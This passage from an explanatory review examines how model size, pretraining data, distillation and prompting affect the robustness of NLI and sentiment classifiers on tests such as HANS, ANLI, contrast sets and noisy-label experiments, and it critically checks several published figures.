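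*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that RoBERTa becomes more likely to follow linguistic rules rather than surface ones as its pretraining text increases. A model may represent a grammatical feature well before it has had enough pretraining to rely on that feature in fine-tuning, which would help to explain how BERT could do well on grammar tests and still follow the overlap rule on HANS.

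If the training data contain a few exceptions, a better pretrained model may learn more from them. If the data contain none, the result depends on the model's existing biases, and adding exceptions is a more direct way to teach the intended rule.

More parameters also do not reliably prevent large generative models from learning shortcuts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models on instructions that contained misleading features. In one setting with a 90 per cent share of such features, accuracy after ordinary supervised training fell slightly with model size, from 33.8 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model to 33.4 for the 8-billion model and 31.4 for the 70-billion model. With DPO, a preference-based training method, accuracy rose with size, from 35.8 to 37.2 to 38.2 per cent. The task was instruction following, so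 these results are only indirect evidence about sentiment and NLI classifiers.

### NLI tests that remain hard

Gupta and colleagues also ran tests designed to be difficult. For each test, they report the best accuracy among models that scored at least 85 per cent on familiar data. The last column shows how many percentage points that model fell below its score on familiar data. A minus sign means it did better on the hard test.

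| NLI test | Best accuracy (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| MNLI "hard" items | 88.4 | 3.0 |
| SNLI "hard" items | 85.5 | 6.6 |
| SNLI with counterfactual edits | 82.9 | 9.2 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 66.0 | 26.1 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 53.5 | 38.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| Stress tests, worst and best | 76.8–90.6 | 14.4–0.9 |

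Models have clearly improved since 2018, when the best network that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 64.1 per cent on MNLI's hard items. After training on MNLI, DeBERTa-v3-base, with only 184 million parameters, scored 98.5 per cent on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. BERT had failed most of the pairs in that part whose premise did not entail the hypothesis, so better pretraining or design can improve results greatly without a very large model.

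The other two parts of HANS are further from solved than their scores make them look, because always answering "entailment" would score 50 per cent. If the best model got every entailed pair right, its 71.2 per cent on the constituent test would mean that it got about 42 per cent of the non-entailed pairs right. On the same assumption, it got about 41 per cent of them right on the subsequence test. BERT got 16 per cent of the non-entailed pairs right on the constituent test and 4 per cent on the subsequence test.

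Gupta and colleagues also list 98.9 per cent for HANS as a whole, which must be a mistake. The three parts are the same size, so even a model with the best score on every part would average only 80.1 per cent. The overall figure is the same as the lexical-overlap score, so it probably came from that part alone.

Better training data may narrow the remaining gaps. When Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B on WANLI, a newer, higher-quality NLI dataset, the model no longer lost accuracy on any part of HANS, on SNLI's hard items or on the counterfactual edits. However, its accuracy on WANLI was only 78.3 per cent, and a small gap is easier to achieve when the starting accuracy is low. The actual scores on the hard tests are therefore a better basis than the gap for judging whether the new training data are better.

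### Sentiment, simple skills and contrast sets

Sentiment classifiers did much better than NLI classifiers on the hard tests. The best one scored 95.7 per cent on IMDb reviews that Gardner and colleagues edited by hand, compared with 84.2 for BERT in 2020 and 93.9 for people. On another set of IMDb reviews with counterfactual edits, the best classifier scored 94.5 per cent. These reviews are long and give many clues to the writer's opinion, so high scores on them don't rule out errors on a short sentence in which one "not" determines the label.

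A model can score well on a task and still fail on its simplest examples. Gupta and colleagues applied 53 CheckList tests to 19 models that detect duplicate questions. Every model scored over 89 per cent on ordinary test data, but each scored 95 per cent or lower on more than 55 per cent of the CheckList tests. On seven tests, no model scored above 60 per cent.

Larger models usually did better, and T5's versions with 3 and 11 billion parameters beat its smaller ones. But the gains were irregular, and on several tests accuracy fell by ten per cent from one size to the next, so a team can't assume that an upgrade preserves the smaller model's skills. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, did no better than T5-11B.

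Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, on contrast sets, giving it eight worked examples per task. On every dataset, its accuracy on the original items was much higher than its consistency across whole sets. Asking for reasoning before the answer did not improve consistency on any dataset. Consistency was high only on IMDb. Most of the other datasets test reading comprehension, so the results suggest that NLI may have the same problem but do not measure it.

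### Attacks that look more successful than they are

A large model can also appear fragile because the test is faulty. Gupta and colleagues examined five programs that edit a text until a classifier changes its answer. The usual success rate counts every changed answer, but they counted a change only if the edit left the correct label unchanged and a separate detector did not recognise that the text had been edited.

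For GPT-2 XL trained on MNLI, the success rate of one word-substitution attack fell from 94.9 to 6 per cent. The success rate of an attack that misspells words fell by 51.5 percentage points on MNLI. For three of the five attacks, GPT-4 judged that about 40 per cent of the edits changed which label was correct, but Gupta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 is wrong 10 to 20 per cent of the time.

The 6 per cent figure is for a classifier protected by a detector trained on the same attack. If 40 per cent of the edits changed the label, perhaps 55 per cent would still have fooled an unprotected GPT-2 XL. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for checking the labels than for trusting the model.

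### Negation

Evidence that size helps with negation is weak. *Language models are not naysayers* found little benefit from size among prompted models. In more recent tests by Doan and colleagues, the smaller Phi-4 Mini did far better than Gemma 2 9B.

Fine-tuned models can also score well for the wrong reason. After training on SNLI, T5-3B scored 92.9 per cent on the double-negation items of a diagnostic set that Gupta and colleagues used, about the same as on SNLI itself. But a model may answer such items correctly by ignoring both negations, as DeBERTa did on ScoNe after standard training, so T5-3B's score is weak evidence that it understands double negation.

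Results on the stress tests are more encouraging. The best model in Gupta and colleagues' study scored 76.8 per cent even on the worst of them, whereas no encoder tested by Aspillaga and colleagues scored above 60 on the negation test. But newer models may have become better at ignoring the added clause without becoming better at handling a "not" that changes the answer. DeBERTa's perfect scores after training on ScoNe suggest that suitable examples help more than extra parameters.

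### Wrong labels in the training data

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, seem to contradict the favourable results for pretraining, but they tested robustness to wrong labels in the training data, not to misspelled text. They flipped a share of the labels in SST-2 and IMDb, trained ten models, and tested them on correctly labelled reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models.

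| Model | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 91.36 | 80.39 | 10.97 |
| BERT-large | 93.65 | 87.97 | 5.68 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.85 | 88.65 | 6.20 |
| Recurrent network with word2vec vectors | 86.25 | 82.93 | 3.32 |
| Sum of word2vec vectors | 80.76 | 80.53 | 0.23 |

The two large pretrained models were still the most accurate after the flips, but the older models in the table lost less accuracy, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that pretrained models are less robust to noisy data. Their measure divides the change in noise by the change in accuracy, so a classifier can score well because its accuracy is steady, even if it was never high. One that always answered "positive" would have an infinite score because its accuracy would not change.

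Their summary also exaggerates the loss for pretrained models. It gives the group an accuracy of 94.25 per cent without flips and 80.39 per cent with 30 per cent flipped, a loss of almost 14 points. But 94.25 is the average of the two large models, while 80.39 is the score of BERT-base alone. The two large models lost about six points each.

BERT-large lost about half as much as BERT-base, which suggests that more parameters helped. RoBERTa-large, which was pretrained on more text, lost slightly more than BERT-large, so the extra text did not appear to help. Chance in training could partly explain either difference. A team with unreliable labels would benefit from correcting a sample of them, because even a large model loses several points when a third of its labels are wrong.

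### What small models inherit

Many teams can't afford to run a large model on every text, so they use distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns from both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities:

loss = (1 − λ) × loss on the correct label + λ × distance between the teacher's and student's probabilities

The setting λ determines how much the student imitates the teacher. If the teacher relies on word overlap for some pairs, the student can learn to do the same from the teacher's probabilities. The correct labels don't prevent this, because the shortcut predicts them correctly on most of the training data.

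Kannangara and Dutta distilled two families of models, DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen2.5, and report that students fall further behind their teachers on shifted data than on familiar data. Their main results cover only the students, so we can't calculate from them how much of the teachers' robustness the students kept. The table shows the students' accuracy in per cent after ordinary distillation. Customer Reviews is a dataset of product reviews.

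| Task | Test | DeBERTa student | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | MNLI (familiar) | 82.0 | 81.9 |
| NLI | SNLI | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| NLI | HANS | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| Sentiment | SST-2 (familiar) | 92.7 | 93.5 |
| Sentiment | Yelp | 91.4 | 84.7 |
| Sentiment | Customer Reviews | 87.3 | 74.6 |

Both students did barely better on HANS than a classifier that always answers "entailment". The Qwen student has about seven times as many parameters as the DeBERTa student, yet lost far more accuracy on new kinds of review. Its scores on Customer Reviews also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. The two models also differ in design and pretraining, but the comparison shows that parameter count is a poor basis for choosing a small classifier.

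To improve the students, Kannangara and Dutta had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases of each training example. They then measured how much the teacher's predictions differed between the versions and gave less weight to examples on which it was inconsistent:

weight = exp(−average disagreement / τ)

With τ set to 1, an example on which the teacher's predictions always agree has a weight of 1, and one with an average disagreement of 0.5 has a weight of 0.61. The method rescales the weights to average 1 within each batch before using them.

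This method raised the DeBERTa student's HANS accuracy from 52.3 to 61.5 per cent. But paraphrases without the weights raised it to 61.0, and the half-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Adding the weights helped the Qwen student more, raising its SNLI accuracy from 77.0 per cent with paraphrases alone to 80.6. On SST-2, however, the full method lowered Qwen's accuracy from 93.5 to 90.1 per cent. The paraphrases are worth trying first, since they are simpler and account for most of DeBERTa's gain on HANS.

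A teacher can also be consistent without using the right evidence. Paraphrases of a negated sentence usually keep the negation, so a teacher that ignores "not" could give all of them the same wrong answer, and the method would then give that example a high weight.

### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

Prompting a general model removes some of the risk of learning a dataset's shortcuts, but the model can be less accurate to begin with. Gupta and colleagues gave Mistral-7B worked examples instead of fine-tuning it. It scored below 70 per cent on ordinary NLI data and did badly on most of the hard NLI tests. For some shifts, its scores on familiar and shifted data were similar only because both were low.

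Newer general models are much more accurate. In Aluguvelly's tests of informal text, GPT-4o-mini lost less accuracy on SNLI than the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, though its final accuracy was still slightly lower. A team should compare final accuracy on its own difficult texts, because the classifier that loses less accuracy isn't necessarily the better one.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that prompted models become robust on a task once they master it. They tested nine open models on six datasets, from IMDb to graduate-level science questions. They tried 24 variations of the prompt and settings on each of 100 examples per dataset. These included paraphrases, different worked examples, random characters and changes in temperature, which controls how random the output is. They called a model robust on an example only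 if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

Accuracy explained 92.4 per cent of the variance in this measure. On IMDb, the models were 95 to 97 per cent accurate and gave consistent answers for 81 to 94 per cent of the reviews. A model with 96 per cent accuracy that made its errors independently would get all 24 versions right for only about 38 per cent of the reviews (0.96²⁴). Ashury-Tahan and colleagues take the difference as evidence that consistency is more than a by-product of high accuracy.

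That baseline is easy to beat because errors are rarely independent. A review that is hard in one version is usually hard in the others. A model that misclassified the same four reviews out of 100 in every version would have 96 per cent accuracy and perfect consistency. The correlation also comes partly from comparing very easy datasets with very hard ones, so it is little help in comparing two models with similar accuracy on one task.

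Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, two versions of gpt-oss were one point apart in accuracy, but the version with 120 billion parameters was consistent on 78 per cent of the questions and the one with 20 billion on 56 per cent. McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT also differed in robustness despite similar accuracy.

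Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also tested only changes that preserve the meaning, so their suggestion that researchers can put less effort into measuring robustness doesn't apply to edits that should change the answer. It may be reasonable for prompt wording on easy tasks, but even on IMDb, 6 to 19 per cent of the reviews received different answers depending on the prompt or settings.

### What to expect from each kind of test

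Scale also has uneven effects on the remaining tests. Larger models usually lose a smaller share of their score to typos, but RoBERTa-large lost nearly as much accuracy on informal SNLI text as the much smaller ELECTRA. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 kept similar shares of their performance when nouns were missing. The table shows what a team can expect from a larger model or from more, or more varied, pretraining text.

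| Type of test | Do more parameters help? | Does more or more varied text help? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews from a new domain | Little, since small models often pass | Yes | Good for reviews, weaker for other text |
| NLI in a new genre | Little on telephone calls, letters and captions | Probably | Good for these genres, but dialogue is still hard |
| Word overlap | Probably, but unevenly | Probably | Moderate, because newer models differ in several ways |
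| NLI pairs written or edited to be hard | Partly, with large gaps on ANLI | Unclear | Moderate |
| Negation that changes the label | Not consistently | Unclear | Moderate for prompted models, weak for fine-tuned ones |
| Misspelling | Usually | Unclear | Moderate |
| Emoji, slang and filler words | A little | Unclear | Weak |
| Shuffled or missing words | Little | Unclear | Weak, from few comparisons of size |
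| Wrong training labels | Yes, from BERT-base to BERT-large | No clear gain | Weak |
| Changes to the prompt | Sometimes a great deal | Unclear | Weak for size, stronger for the link with accuracy |
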